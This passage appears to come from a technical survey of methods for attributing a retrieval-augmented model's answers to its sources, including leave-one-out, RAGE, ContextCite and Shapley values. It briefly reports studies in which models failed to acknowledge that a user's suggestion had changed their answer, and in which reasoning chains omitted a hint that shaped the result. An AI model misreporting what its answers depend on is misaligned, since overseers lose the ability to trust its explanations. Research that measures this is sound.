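| Simple (175) | 0.771 | 0.811 | 0.817 |
| Complex (189) | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.783 |
| Answer in a passage (98) | 0.816 | 0.847 | 0.806 |
| Answer in a list (123) | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.821 |
| Answer in a table (143) | 0.755 | 0.762 | 0.776 |
| English (192) | 0.807 | 0.765 | 0.786 |
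| German (172) | 0.733 | 0.820 | 0.814 |

Overall, the full method was right on about ten more questions than the baseline, and grouping accounted for only three of them. The method was right on 14 more questions in German but four fewer in English. One possible reason for the German gain is that the baseline had to match German answers to English wiki text, while RAGONITE compared one answer with another.

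I don't think these figures show that removal finds causes better than similarity does. The test measures only whether the top passage comes from the right page, which suits the similarity baseline because an answer usually resembles the text that supports it.

### Random variation

A language model usually picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If an investigator removes a passage, runs the model once and gets a different answer, the removal may not have caused the change.

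RAGONITE reduces this problem by averaging over m runs, but the average still includes the ordinary variation between answers. Suppose the investigator in the bridge example runs the unaltered prompt three more times, and the new answers have similarities of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.95 to the original, an average of 0.93. Removing the history also gave 0.93, so its contribution of 0.07 is what one would expect from changing nothing. Subtracting this baseline leaves 0 for the history, and 0.40 − 0.07 = 0.33 for the notice and the news item.

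Rauba and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a statistical test. They generate k answers from the original prompt and k from the altered one, then compute the similarities among the original answers and the similarities between the original answers and those from the altered prompt. If the alteration had no effect, the two sets of similarities should look alike. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between them measures how far they differ.

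To find out how large a difference chance could produce, the investigator pools all 2k answers, splits them at random into two new sets, and computes the divergence again, repeating this many times. The p-value is roughly the proportion of random splits that produce a divergence at least as large as the original sets did. The shuffling reuses these answers, so it needs no further model calls.

Very small samples are still not enough. With three answers from each prompt, there are only 20 ways to split the six into two groups of three, so the p-value can hardly go below 0.05. Testing many passages also makes false alarms more likely. If ten irrelevant passages each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Rauba and colleagues' method includes a correction for this. The test can also miss changes that the similarity measure doesn't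 capture well. If changing a date barely alters an answer's embedding, more samples won't help much.

With a large sample, by contrast, a test of whether two distributions are exactly equal may flag a change that no user would care about. *Testing for LLM response differences* (Acharyya et al., 2025) points out that even rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can shift the distribution of responses. The paper develops a test, for yes-or-no responses, of whether the shift is larger than irrelevant changes produce. For RAG, this suggests comparing the removal of the notice with matched control removals as well as with repeated runs.

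Setting the sampling temperature to zero makes the model always take the most probable token, which removes most of the variation. It also makes the result depend on near-ties. If removing a source lowers the probability of "14" from 0.51 to 0.49 and "21" becomes more probable, the answer changes from "14" to "21" even though the probabilities have hardly changed.

### Influence through text the model has already written

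Teacher forcing avoids random variation by holding text fixed, but the fixed text can hide a source's influence. Suppose the model's answer is "The council has confirmed that the bridge reopens on 14 May. Drivers can use it again from 14 May." The method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues allows an investigator to score only the second sentence. The first sentence then stays in the model's context, so the model can copy the date from it even when both passages are removed. In that case, the passages get scores near zero even though the date came from them.

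Scoring the whole answer would show the drop in probability at the first date. The problem is worse with reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before the final answer. The probabilities below are invented.

| The notice and the news item | The reasoning | Probability of "14 May" |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Original | 0.97 |
| Removed | Original | 0.95 |
| Removed | Written again | 0.10 |

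Keeping the original reasoning measures only the passages' direct effect on the final answer, which was a fall of 0.02. The fall was 0.87 when the model reasoned again, which measures their total effect.

Research on reasoning models suggests that the gap can be large. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability of the answer after each reasoning step. The models typically settled on an answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and later steps left its probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. If an investigator removes a passage but keeps the original reasoning past that point, the answer will probably change very little.

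Checking whether the reasoning mentions a source doesn't reliably show whether the source affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses prompts that contain a hint about the answer and separates the hint's direct effect from the part that passes through the reasoning. The reasoning carried a non-trivial part of the effect even when it never mentioned the hint.

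One remedy is to score the reasoning too. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) measures how much removing each prompt word changes the log-probability of the whole reasoning chain. Using these scores to suppress misleading words raised accuracy on arithmetic tasks by up to 8.9 percentage points. This is some evidence that the scores identify words that matter. But a reasoning chain can run to hundreds of tokens, so small changes in preferred wording may add up to a large score.

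Another remedy is to trace influence one stage at a time. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) proposes "thought attribution", which traces a final response back to the model's intermediate thoughts. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence backwards through the turns of a conversation. It uses the term "provenance collapse" for cases where the true source scores low because an intermediate turn restated it.

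*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) combines the stages with a method called CAGE, which scores how much each generated sentence depends on the prompt and on every earlier generated sentence. CAGE sets negative scores to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, multiplies them along each path back to the prompt, and adds the paths together. Suppose 0.8 of the influence on the final sentence comes from an earlier generated sentence and 0.2 from the bridge's history. If 0.9 of the influence on the earlier sentence comes from the notice and 0.1 from the history, the notice gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the history gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If the method counted only direct influence, the notice would get 0.

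Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences added. They measured the share of relevant sentences that received roughly equal credit. When the underlying scores came from replacing sentences and recording the fall in log-probability, CAGE raised this share from 0.19–0.26 to 0.42–0.44 across four models. Methods that spread credit evenly do better on this measure, so it may exaggerate the benefit. CAGE also did better on a test that doesn't assume equal credit, in which they deleted the highest-scoring sentences and recorded how far the answer's probability fell. CAGE discards negative scores, so it can't represent a source that made the answer less likely.

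### Influence through later searches

In a system that searches several times, a passage can also affect which passages the model retrieves next. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, describe a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first search returned a passage that names the governor, Linda Lingle, but not the party. The model used her name in its next query and found the party in the results. The first passage would look almost useless if it were removed while the later search results were kept.

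Mukhopadhyay and colleagues instead deleted each passage and let the model continue searching from that point. They scored the effect on the final answer, the results of the next query and the number of turns. Across 23,322 observations, 35.7% of passages helped the search by this score but didn't help a model that read only that passage and the question. The correlation between the two kinds of usefulness was −0.026.

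Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate that two unrelated measures would have given 35.6%, almost the same as the observed 35.7%, because only 3.3% of passages helped the model that read them in isolation. The median effect of a deletion was zero, and on average deletions slightly improved the final answers. Some passages may have counted as helpful only because removing them sent the search down a different path. The experiment used a temperature of zero and identical hardware, which limits random variation but does not rule it out. Replaying the unaltered searches several times would show how much they vary on their own.

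Keeping the other steps of a search fixed can work better than letting the search continue. Pothuru and colleagues planted a false fact at a known step of a search, let the model finish, and tested ways of finding that step from the failed run. One method restored the correct passages at a single step, kept the results of the other steps and asked for a new answer. When the error was at the second step, this method identified that step in 59% of 51 failures, compared with 14% for restoring a step and then letting the model search again.

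A likely reason is that the methods tried the earliest step first. Restarting from the first step also replaces the corrupted results at the second, so the answer may become correct again, and the error is then attributed to the first step. Both methods also had access to the correct answer, which someone investigating a real failure usually wouldn't have.

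## Removing one source, or the smallest set that changes the answer

Once an investigator has chosen an alteration and a way to measure change, they must use the results to estimate how each source affects the answer. The simplest way is to remove the sources one at a time.

### Leave-one-out

*Leave-one-out* scores a source by how much f falls when the investigator removes that source alone from the full context:

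LOO(i) = f(all sources) − f(all sources except i).

In the bridge example, the scores are 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04 for the council notice (A), 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 for the news item (B) and 0 for the history (C). The method takes one run per source plus one for the full context, and faster versions exist.

The score of 0.04 means that, for this model and question, deleting the notice (A) from a prompt that also contains B and C makes the answer slightly less probable. The score depends on the other sources in the prompt. If the retriever had not returned B, which repeats the date, deleting A would have lowered f from 0.88 to 0.10, and A's score would have been 0.78.

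*Atlas* (2022) also uses leave-one-out, but to train a retriever. It removes each retrieved document in turn, computes the log-probability of the answer, and applies a softmax to the negatives of these values. The retriever then learns to match the resulting shares. Without a temperature setting, a document's share is inversely proportional to the answer's probability without that document. In the bridge example, the shares are 34.1% for A, 33.3% for B and 32.6% for C, so training on this question would barely help the retriever distinguish the notice from the history.

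When a service returns only text, an investigator can count answers instead. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) remove one piece of information and generate four new answers. They call the information influential if the original answer matched the one it points to and at most one new answer does. They call it non-influential if the original answer didn't match or if at least three new answers do. If the original matched and exactly two new answers do, they leave it unscored. If a notice points to "14 May" and the model gives that answer 86% of the time without the notice, this test would classify the notice as non-influential in about 90% of trials.

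Zhou and colleagues say their test measures dependence, "not internal reliance". Even if the model took the date from the notice every time, the notice would still count as non-influential because the news item could replace it.

They used the removal test to check whether models can report what their answers depend on. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, nine of eleven frontier models acknowledged it in only 1% to 31% of cases, so asking the model is a poor substitute for removing the source. Training four open models on labels from the removal test improved their reports considerably, to a balanced accuracy of 0.85 to 0.90, where random guessing scores 0.50.

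Leave-one-out predicts only weakly whether a claim came from the passages or from the model's training. Abbas and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen claim of one kind scores higher than one of the other kind. Across six models, leave-one-out had an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the whole context gave 0.619 to 0.751. They suggest that deletion weakens the support for every value the model might state, without forcing a choice between them.

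### Necessity and sufficiency

A source is *necessary* for an answer if the answer changes without it. It is *sufficient* if it alone restores the answer. The council notice is sufficient, because f is 0.88 when it is the only passage in the prompt. It isn't necessary, because f is still 0.86 without it. The news item is also sufficient but not necessary, and the history is neither.

Leave-one-out tests only necessity. To test sufficiency, the investigator has to remove everything else. *SelfCite* (2025) combines the two tests to score a set of cited sentences E:

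necessity = log P(R | C, Q) − log P(R | C without E, Q)

sufficiency = log P(R | E, Q) − log P(R | C, Q).

The full-context term cancels when one adds the scores, so the sum compares the cited text alone with everything except the cited text. These are the values for the bridge example, with whole passages as the cited text:

| Cited passages | Necessity | Sufficiency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.045 | −0.022 | 0.023 |
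| B | 0.022 | −0.045 | −0.023 |
| C | 0 | −2.197 | −2.197 |
| A and B | 2.197 | 0 | 2.197 |
| A, B and C | 2.197 | 0 | 2.197 |

A sufficiency score near zero is good because it means the cited text supports the answer about as well as the full context does. The notice alone has a sufficiency score near zero, but its sum is also near zero because the uncited text includes the news item. Citing both passages gives a much higher sum. But adding the irrelevant history doesn't lower the sum, so the sum can't identify the smallest set that matters.

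Sufficiency also depends on what else is in the prompt. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) defines necessity and sufficiency as probabilities conditional on the rest of the text. In its example, "the movie is brilliant" is sufficient for a positive label because adding it to a negative review would probably raise its score. The film title "Titanic" is neither necessary nor sufficient. By this standard, a notice that restores "14 May" on its own might not be sufficient alongside three articles that give 21 May.

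### RAGE: searching for the smallest set

If no single removal changes the answer, the investigator can try removing pairs, then groups of three. RAGE, which Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues present in *RAGE Against the Machine* (2024), automates this search and can run it in either direction:

- The top-down search starts from the full context. It removes sets of sources, smallest first, until the answer changes.
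- The bottom-up search starts from an empty context. It adds sets of sources, again smallest first, until the model's no-context answer changes to the target answer.

Among sets of equal size, RAGE first tests those with the highest estimated relevance, based on either the retriever's scores or the model's attention to each source. It stops at the first set that changes the answer, or when it reaches a maximum number of tests. Before comparing answers, it converts them to lower case and removes punctuation and surrounding spaces.

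Suppose the model answers "unknown" when it has no date, and RAGE ranks the passages A, B, C. In the top-down search, removing A, B or C alone leaves "14 May" in place. Removing A and B together gives "unknown", so the search ends on its fourth test. The bottom-up search adds A, gets "14 May" and stops after one test. It never tests B, which would also have given "14 May". A bottom-up search therefore finds one sufficient set, but there may be others of the same size.

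Stopping at the first change also makes the search prone to false alarms, because it can run many tests. With ten sources, there are 55 ways to remove one or two of them. If each removal has an independent 2% chance of changing the answer by accident, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 67%. Repeating the test several times on the set the search returns would catch most false alarms.

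In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how many times the tennis player Novak Djokovic was named Player of the Year from 2010 to 2019, and the context has one document for each year. The model answers 5, and RAGE returns the five documents for the years he won. Searching over sets is useful for questions like this because no single document contains the count, but a bottom-up search has to test all 385 smaller sets before it reaches a set of five.

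RAGE can also keep every source and look for the smallest reordering that changes the answer. It measures the similarity of two orders with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. Swapping A and B in the bridge prompt reverses one of the three pairs, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. RAGE tests the orders most similar to the original first and uses the same stopping rule.

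In another example, a user asks which of Djokovic, Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal is the best player, and each retrieved document ranks them by a different statistic. The model answers "Roger Federer". The first document, which ranks Federer highest by match wins, is present in every combination that produces this answer. But when RAGE moves that document to second position, the answer changes to "Novak Djokovic". The answer therefore depends on the document's position as well as its presence, which a deletion test would not have shown.

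That demonstration used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is now old. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, shuffled ten short passages for three newer models and found that the passages' influence depended on their content rather than their position. They suspect that the result might differ for longer prompts.

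### If-then rules

A single changed answer doesn't show whether a source would have the same effect alongside different sources. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) looks for rules that hold in every combination of the retrieved sources. A *retention rule* holds if the output meets a condition whenever the context includes certain sources, and an *omission rule* holds if the output meets a condition whenever the context lacks certain sources. The user chooses the condition, which could be a particular answer or a property that a second model judges, such as whether the answer recommends an ineffective treatment.

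In the bridge example, "whenever A is present, the answer is 14 May" holds in all four combinations that include A. The same rule holds for B but not for C. There is also an omission rule, "whenever A and B are both left out, the answer is not 14 May". The method reports only minimal rules, so it drops the rule for "A and C", which the rule for A already covers.

This is a stricter test of sufficiency than RAGE's bottom-up search, which may test A only on its own. If a fourth passage gave 21 May and the model used that date instead of the one in the notice, A would pass RAGE's test but wouldn't have a retention rule.

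To find retention rules, the algorithm starts with the full set of sources and moves to smaller sets one size at a time. If a set fails the condition, the algorithm skips all its subsets, because a rule for any of them would also have to cover the set that failed. Rorseth and colleagues adapted this shortcut from Apriori, an algorithm for finding items that often occur together in data. In the bridge example, the full set, all three pairs, A alone and B alone pass. C alone fails, so the algorithm skips the empty set and uses seven runs instead of eight.

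The savings are larger when there are more irrelevant sources. On 50 HotpotQA questions with GPT-5 Mini and ten sources each, finding the retention rules took about 500 runs and finding the omission rules about 250, compared with 1,024 for testing every combination. The number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of sources, and Rorseth and colleagues treat ten sources as the practical limit.

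They also checked the rules against the benchmark's labels, using GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each question came with two sources needed to answer it and three distractors. Nearly all the omission rules they found matched the labels' predictions, but they missed many of the predicted rules. They found nearly all the predicted retention rules, along with many that the labels didn't predict. Taking a majority vote over up to ten answers hardly changed these results.

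One reason was that the models often answered correctly without having both necessary sources. They were supposed to return "N/A" when they couldn't infer the answer, but they often guessed, probably because they had been trained on the same Wikipedia articles. Some documents labeled as distractors were also useful. For a question about whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first, a document with the release date of an early Beastie Boys song could replace the one about the band's formation.

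These unpredicted rules may be correct. If a model reliably answers correctly with only one of the two sources, a rule for that source accurately describes the model. The labels instead show which sources a reader would need to corroborate the answer.

A weakness of the set-up, however, is that the program returned "N/A" without running the model when a combination contained no sources. A model that had learned the answer in training and didn't use the context would therefore produce a separate retention rule for every source, even irrelevant ones. Running the model on the empty context would expose this, because the empty set's rule would replace all the others.

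### Deleting from the prompt and deleting from the collection

The same paper describes a medical chatbot that plays down the benefits of pulmonary rehabilitation for Long COVID. It retrieves five documents, and the algorithm finds one minimal rule: whenever documents D2 and D4 are both in the prompt, the answer conflicts with the clinical evidence. The user then temporarily removes one or both from the database.

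The rule covers only prompts made from the five original documents, so it doesn't guarantee that removing D2 from the database will work. The sixth-ranked document will take D2's place in the prompt, and it might contain the same misinformation. The only way to find out is to run the system again.

Removing a passage from the prompt and removing a document from the collection are therefore different interventions, and they can have very different effects. Suppose the fourth-ranked passage for the bridge question is a travel blog, D, that gives the date as 21 May. Write f(ABC) for the probability of "14 May" when the prompt contains A, B and C. Then

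prompt-level effect of A = f(ABC) − f(BC)

collection-level effect of A = f(ABC) − f(BCD).

The prompt-level effect is 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04. If f(BCD) is 0.55, the collection-level effect is 0.35, nearly all of which comes from adding the blog. If the blog repeated the correct date and f(BCD) were 0.91, the collection-level effect would be −0.01. An administrator deciding whether to delete the notice needs the collection-level effect, while someone asking what produced yesterday's answer needs the prompt-level effect.

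Lyu, Grafberger and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Data Importance Learning*, derive a similar result for a simpler kind of system, whose usefulness is the average usefulness of its K retrieved documents. If the collection already holds at least K other documents, adding a document d that ranks in the top K pushes out the one previously in last place, e. The change in usefulness is

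(U(d) − U(e)) / K.

A good document adds nothing if it replaces one that was just as good. The formula assumes that each document contributes independently, which isn't true when a model reads them all in one prompt.

Lyu and colleagues also used leave-one-out at the collection level to clean up bad data. They put false answers into about 40% of the retrieved websites, and accuracy fell from 33.3% to 27.0%. Removing groups of websites with low leave-one-out scores raised it to 31.1%. Their method, which averages a group's effect over many possible versions of the collection, reached 33.5%. The system took a majority vote over ten websites, so removing one group may often have left the vote unchanged and given leave-one-out little to measure.

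Studies don't always make clear which intervention they use. In the search experiments of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, the retriever ranked 50 documents and the model read the top ten. When the researchers deleted one of those ten, they gave the model the other nine without moving the eleventh up. The scores therefore measure the effect of removing a document without replacing it at that step.

Deleting a document from a search index may not fully remove its influence either. Some indexes store documents as a graph and search by following links between them. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) reports that a correctly deleted document can still affect which of the remaining documents a search returns, because the links formed around it persist. Adding documents can worsen this distortion, since they inherit the distorted paths. To learn what the system would have returned if the document had never been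 there, an investigator may have to rebuild the index without it.

### Whether the retriever and generator value the same documents

Collection-level effects depend on both the retriever and the generator, so some researchers explain both. Sudhi and colleagues perturb each separately, and their retriever explanations were 64.7% complete when compared with the words users marked as important.

Randl and colleagues measure whether the documents the retriever ranks highly are also the ones that most influence the generator. They score each document's influence on the answer by removing many different combinations of documents, then compare these scores with the retriever's ranking. They count a "wasted retrieval" when the retriever's top document is not among the few most influential, and a "noise distraction" when the most influential document is not among the retriever's top few.

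With ten documents and a cut-off of three, wasted retrievals occurred in 16.0% to 77.5% of questions and noise distractions in 15.0% to 83.0%, depending on the dataset and models. Two unrelated rankings would give roughly 60% to 70%, depending on how one counts the ranks, so the highest rates were no better than chance. Those rates all came from PopQA, a set of questions about facts in Wikidata, with Llama or Qwen as the generator. With Gemma, the rates on PopQA were between 31.5% and 41.5%.

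Part of this disagreement may be noise. Randl and colleagues found that a few documents usually had high influence on the answer while the rest were clustered near the bottom, so small errors could easily reorder the rest. Their alignment score, WARG, avoids ranking them. It treats a document as used if its share of the total positive influence exceeds 1.5 divided by the number of documents, and h is the number of used documents. Then

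WARG = (mean retriever score of used documents − mean of the others) / (the same difference for the retriever's top h documents).

Suppose the retriever gives A, B and C scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the generator uses only B. The numerator is 0.8 − 0.65 = 0.15 and the denominator is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30, so WARG is 0.5. If the generator had used only A, WARG would be 1. If it had used only C, the formula would give −1.5, which the method raises to its minimum of −1.

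The threshold can fail when a prompt has few passages. With three, a passage needs more than half of the influence to count as used. If A and B had 45% each, neither would qualify and WARG would be undefined. This is less of a problem with the ten documents that Randl and colleagues used, where the threshold is 15%.

High WARG scores were associated with correct answers. Answers that contained a correct label were more than twice as likely to have a high score as a low one on PopQA, and more than four times as likely on QAMPARI, whose questions each have several answers. This doesn't show that improving alignment would improve accuracy, because an easy question, for which the retriever ranks the right document first, would tend to produce both a high score and a correct answer.

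Retrievers rank documents by relevance to the question, but a relevant document may not help answer it, so disagreement isn't always the generator's fault. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) proposes measuring the correlation between relevance and usefulness. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) compared them on 2,724 questions, changing only which documents the model received and their order. It found that relevance scores were an unreliable guide to answer quality, especially when the model received five documents instead of one. Suppose a retriever ranked the history of the Harrow Bridge first because it mentions the bridge most often. If the model ignored the history and used the notice, the history would count as a wasted retrieval even though the answer was correct.

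## Scoring sources from many combinations of removals

Leave-one-out gives the council notice (A) and the news item (B) scores of only 0.04 and 0.02, because each can replace the other. RAGE's search can find that A and B matter together, but it returns a set of passages without a score for each. To score them separately, an investigator also needs to measure A's effect when B is absent.

Testing every combination takes too many runs as the number of sources grows, so most methods test a random sample. Suppose an investigator runs 32 ablations, each removing about half of the sources at random. Roughly 16 of the prompts will contain the notice and 16 won't, and comparing the two groups shows how much the notice matters. The investigator can make the same comparison for every other source using the same 32 runs, whereas each leave-one-out run tests only one source.

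By chance, though, the prompts with the notice may also contain the news item more often than the prompts without it. Regression can correct for this by estimating the effects of all the sources together.

### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, fits a *surrogate model*, a simple model that predicts how the language model responds to ablations. The procedure is as follows:

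1. Draw n random ablation vectors, keeping each source with probability 1/2.
2. Run the language model on each ablated context and compute f(v), the probability of the original answer.
3. Convert each probability to a logit, g(v) = ln(f(v) / (1 − f(v))).
4. Fit a linear model that predicts g(v) as b + w1v1 + … + wdvd.
5. Use the weight wi as the attribution score of source i.

(This logit is a rescaled probability, not the raw token score of the same name.)

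The model is linear so that each source gets a single weight, which can serve as its score. It is fitted to logits, which have no upper or lower limit, because a linear model's predictions can fall below 0 or above 1 and probabilities can't. For example, a linear model fitted directly to the bridge probabilities predicts a probability of 1.085 for the full context. For a long answer, whose exact wording always has a tiny probability, the logit is almost the same as the log-probability.

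The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights. It chooses b and the weights to minimise

(1/2n) Σ_j (g(v_j) − b − Σ_i w_i v_ji)² + λ Σ_i |w_i|,

where v_ji is 1 if ablation j keeps source i and 0 if it doesn't. The first part measures the prediction error. The second is the penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero.

Without the penalty, fitting all eight bridge ablations gives weights of 2.29 for A, 2.11 for B and 0 for C. A weight of 2.29 means that adding the notice multiplies the odds of "14 May" by about ten, on average over prompts with and without the news item. With λ = 0.01, the value that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, the weights fall slightly to 2.25 and 2.07. The surrogate's predictions without the penalty are not very accurate:

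| Passages with the date that remain | Actual f | Actual logit | Predicted logit | Predicted f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 2.20 | 3.15 | 0.96 |
| A only | 0.88 | 1.99 | 1.04 | 0.74 |
| B only | 0.86 | 1.82 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.20 | −1.25 | 0.22 |

In a linear model, the notice adds the same amount whether or not the news item is present, but that isn't true here. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this problem when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding out a few ablations and checking how well the linear model predicts their results.

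The fit can be much better when sources contribute different facts. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from 98 sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

That example used only 32 ablations to estimate 98 weights, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit the results perfectly. The LASSO penalty matters here because it favors solutions in which most weights are zero, which is reasonable if most sentences don't affect the answer. In that case, the number of ablations needed in theory grows in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sources and k is the number that matter. Going from 100 sources to 200 raises log d by only 15%.

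To check that k is usually small, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one at a time and counted those whose removal at least doubled or halved the probability of a statement. They usually found few, even in long contexts. But this count misses sources that can replace each other. In the bridge example, neither A nor B would be counted, so answers may depend on more sources than the test suggests.

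The last design choice is to draw every combination with equal probability. In a context of 100 sentences, a random ablation then nearly always keeps between 40 and 60. The scores therefore measure what a sentence adds to a context with about half its sentences removed, whereas leave-one-out uses the full context as its baseline. MExGen's version of LIME instead removes only a few units at a time.

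Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) prove in *Kernel Banzhaf* that fitting an unpenalised linear model to every combination, counting each combination equally, gives weights that are Banzhaf values. A source's Banzhaf value is the average change it makes when added to each combination of the other sources. ContextCite's scores therefore approximate the Banzhaf values of the logit, with differences due to sampling and the penalty.

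### Top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate scores with two measures, both based on further removals. The *top-k log-probability drop* is

log P(R | C, Q) − log P(R | C without the k highest-scoring sources, Q).

A larger drop means the method found sources that matter more. In the bridge example, a method that ranks the passages A, B, C gets a drop of 0.045 for k = 1 and 2.197 for k = 2. A method that ranks them C, A, B gets drops of 0 and 0.045.

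The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests all the scores together. The investigator draws new random ablations and, for each one, adds up the scores of the sources that remain. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities, so it compares only their order. It is 1 if the two orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

ContextCite's weights have an LDS of 1 in the bridge example, even though the surrogate's predictions were inaccurate. The leave-one-out scores of 0.04, 0.02 and 0 also have an LDS of 1, because they rank the combinations in the same order. A high LDS therefore doesn't show that the scores are the right size.

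In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used these measures to test ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small and now old models. They took up to 1,000 examples from each of HotpotQA, TyDi QA (questions about a single Wikipedia article) and CNN DailyMail (news articles to summarise). Each source was a sentence, and they scored each sentence of the model's response separately. They compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and the similarity between source and response.

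With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat every other method, and it improved further with 64, 128 and 256. At k = 1 it could at best match leave-one-out, which by definition finds the most damaging single removal. However, TyDi QA contexts averaged 166 sentences, so leave-one-out needed about five times as many runs on them as ContextCite with 32 ablations. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B also favoured ContextCite.

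ContextCite was less accurate, as measured by LDS, when the sources were single words, though it still matched or beat the alternatives. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do. Both would make a sparse linear model a worse fit.

*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on newer models. It used classifiers built from language models, including Gemma 4, that choose among fixed answers instead of generating text. On 3,279 questions from seven datasets, ContextCite with 128 ablations was among the leading existing methods for finding the evidence that people had marked, but it took about twice as long as leave-one-out. Because people chose the evidence, the comparison tests corroboration, meaning whether a source supports the answer, rather than whether the source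 drove the model's answer.

### Shapley values

The *Shapley value* is another way to average a source's effect over different combinations. Starting with an empty context, we add the sources one at a time and record the change in f after each addition. A source's Shapley value is the average change it produces over all possible orders. The order determines only which sources are already present when a source is added. The passages keep their original positions in the prompt.

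The three bridge passages have six possible orders. C never changes f, so only the order of A and B matters:

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before B (three orders) | 0.88 − 0.10 = 0.78 | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B before A (three orders) | 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04 | 0.86 − 0.10 = 0.76 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.80 |

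As a formula, with D for the set of all d sources and S for a set that doesn't include source i, the Shapley value is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ].

The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the sources in S come before i. Leave-one-out uses only the term in which S contains every source except i.

The Shapley value is the only scoring rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

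- Efficiency: the scores add up to f(D) − f(∅), the difference between the full context and an empty one.
- Symmetry: two sources that make the same difference to every combination get the same score.
- Null player: a source that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Additivity: if one adds two value functions together, each source's score for the sum is the sum of its two scores.

The value function is whatever the investigator measures for each combination, such as f or its logarithm. On the logit scale, the Shapley values of A and B are 2.29 and 2.11, the same as ContextCite's unpenalised weights, because Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal when only two sources matter.

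Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ when more sources matter. Suppose all three passages gave the date, and any one of them was enough to raise f from 0.10 to 0.90. Each would have a Shapley value of about 0.27, and the three would add up to 0.80. The Banzhaf values would be 0.20 each and add up to only 0.60, because adding a passage changes f only when both of the others are absent, which is one of their four possible combinations.

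### Estimating Shapley values

Exact Shapley values require a run for every combination of sources. Randl and colleagues, who use Shapley values to measure each document's influence, note that this is feasible only for small numbers of documents. The most straightforward approximation, according to *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023), is *permutation sampling*, which averages each source's credit over a random sample of orders. With ten sources, each new order takes up to nine runs, so a budget of 32 runs covers only three or four orders. TMC-Shapley, a common version, saves some runs by stopping partway through an order.

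KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, uses regression instead. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes it as the problem of choosing b and the weights to minimise

Σ_S π(S) × (b + Σ_{i in S} w_i − f(S))²,

over all combinations except the empty and full ones. There are two constraints: b must equal f(∅), and b plus all the weights must equal f(D). The importance of each combination is

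π(S) = (d − 1) / [ (d choose |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ].

With this choice of π, the weights are exactly the Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP fits the model to a sample of combinations. *Shapley Values* (2025) points out that if f is linear, the estimates are exact once the sample is varied enough to determine the weights. Otherwise, they have some sampling error.

KernelSHAP and ContextCite thus fit the same kind of linear model but weight combinations differently. With ten sources, π is 70 times as large for a combination of one source as for a combination of five. If KernelSHAP samples in proportion to π, about 39% of its ablations keep exactly one or nine sources, compared with 2% for ContextCite.

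Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two methods and found that ContextCite's top-ranked sources produced larger drops, especially with few ablations. This is a practical advantage for long contexts, but it doesn't show that ContextCite estimates Shapley values better, because the top-k drop doesn't measure that.

### TokenShapley

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values for individual tokens by replacing the language model with a much simpler predictor. For every token in the context, it stores an entry containing the token and an embedding of the text just before it. To explain a token in the answer, it embeds the question and the answer so far, then finds the entries with the most similar preceding text. These entries vote on the next token, with closer matches counting for more. A set of entries has a value of 1 if its vote favours the token that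 the language model actually wrote, and 0 otherwise.

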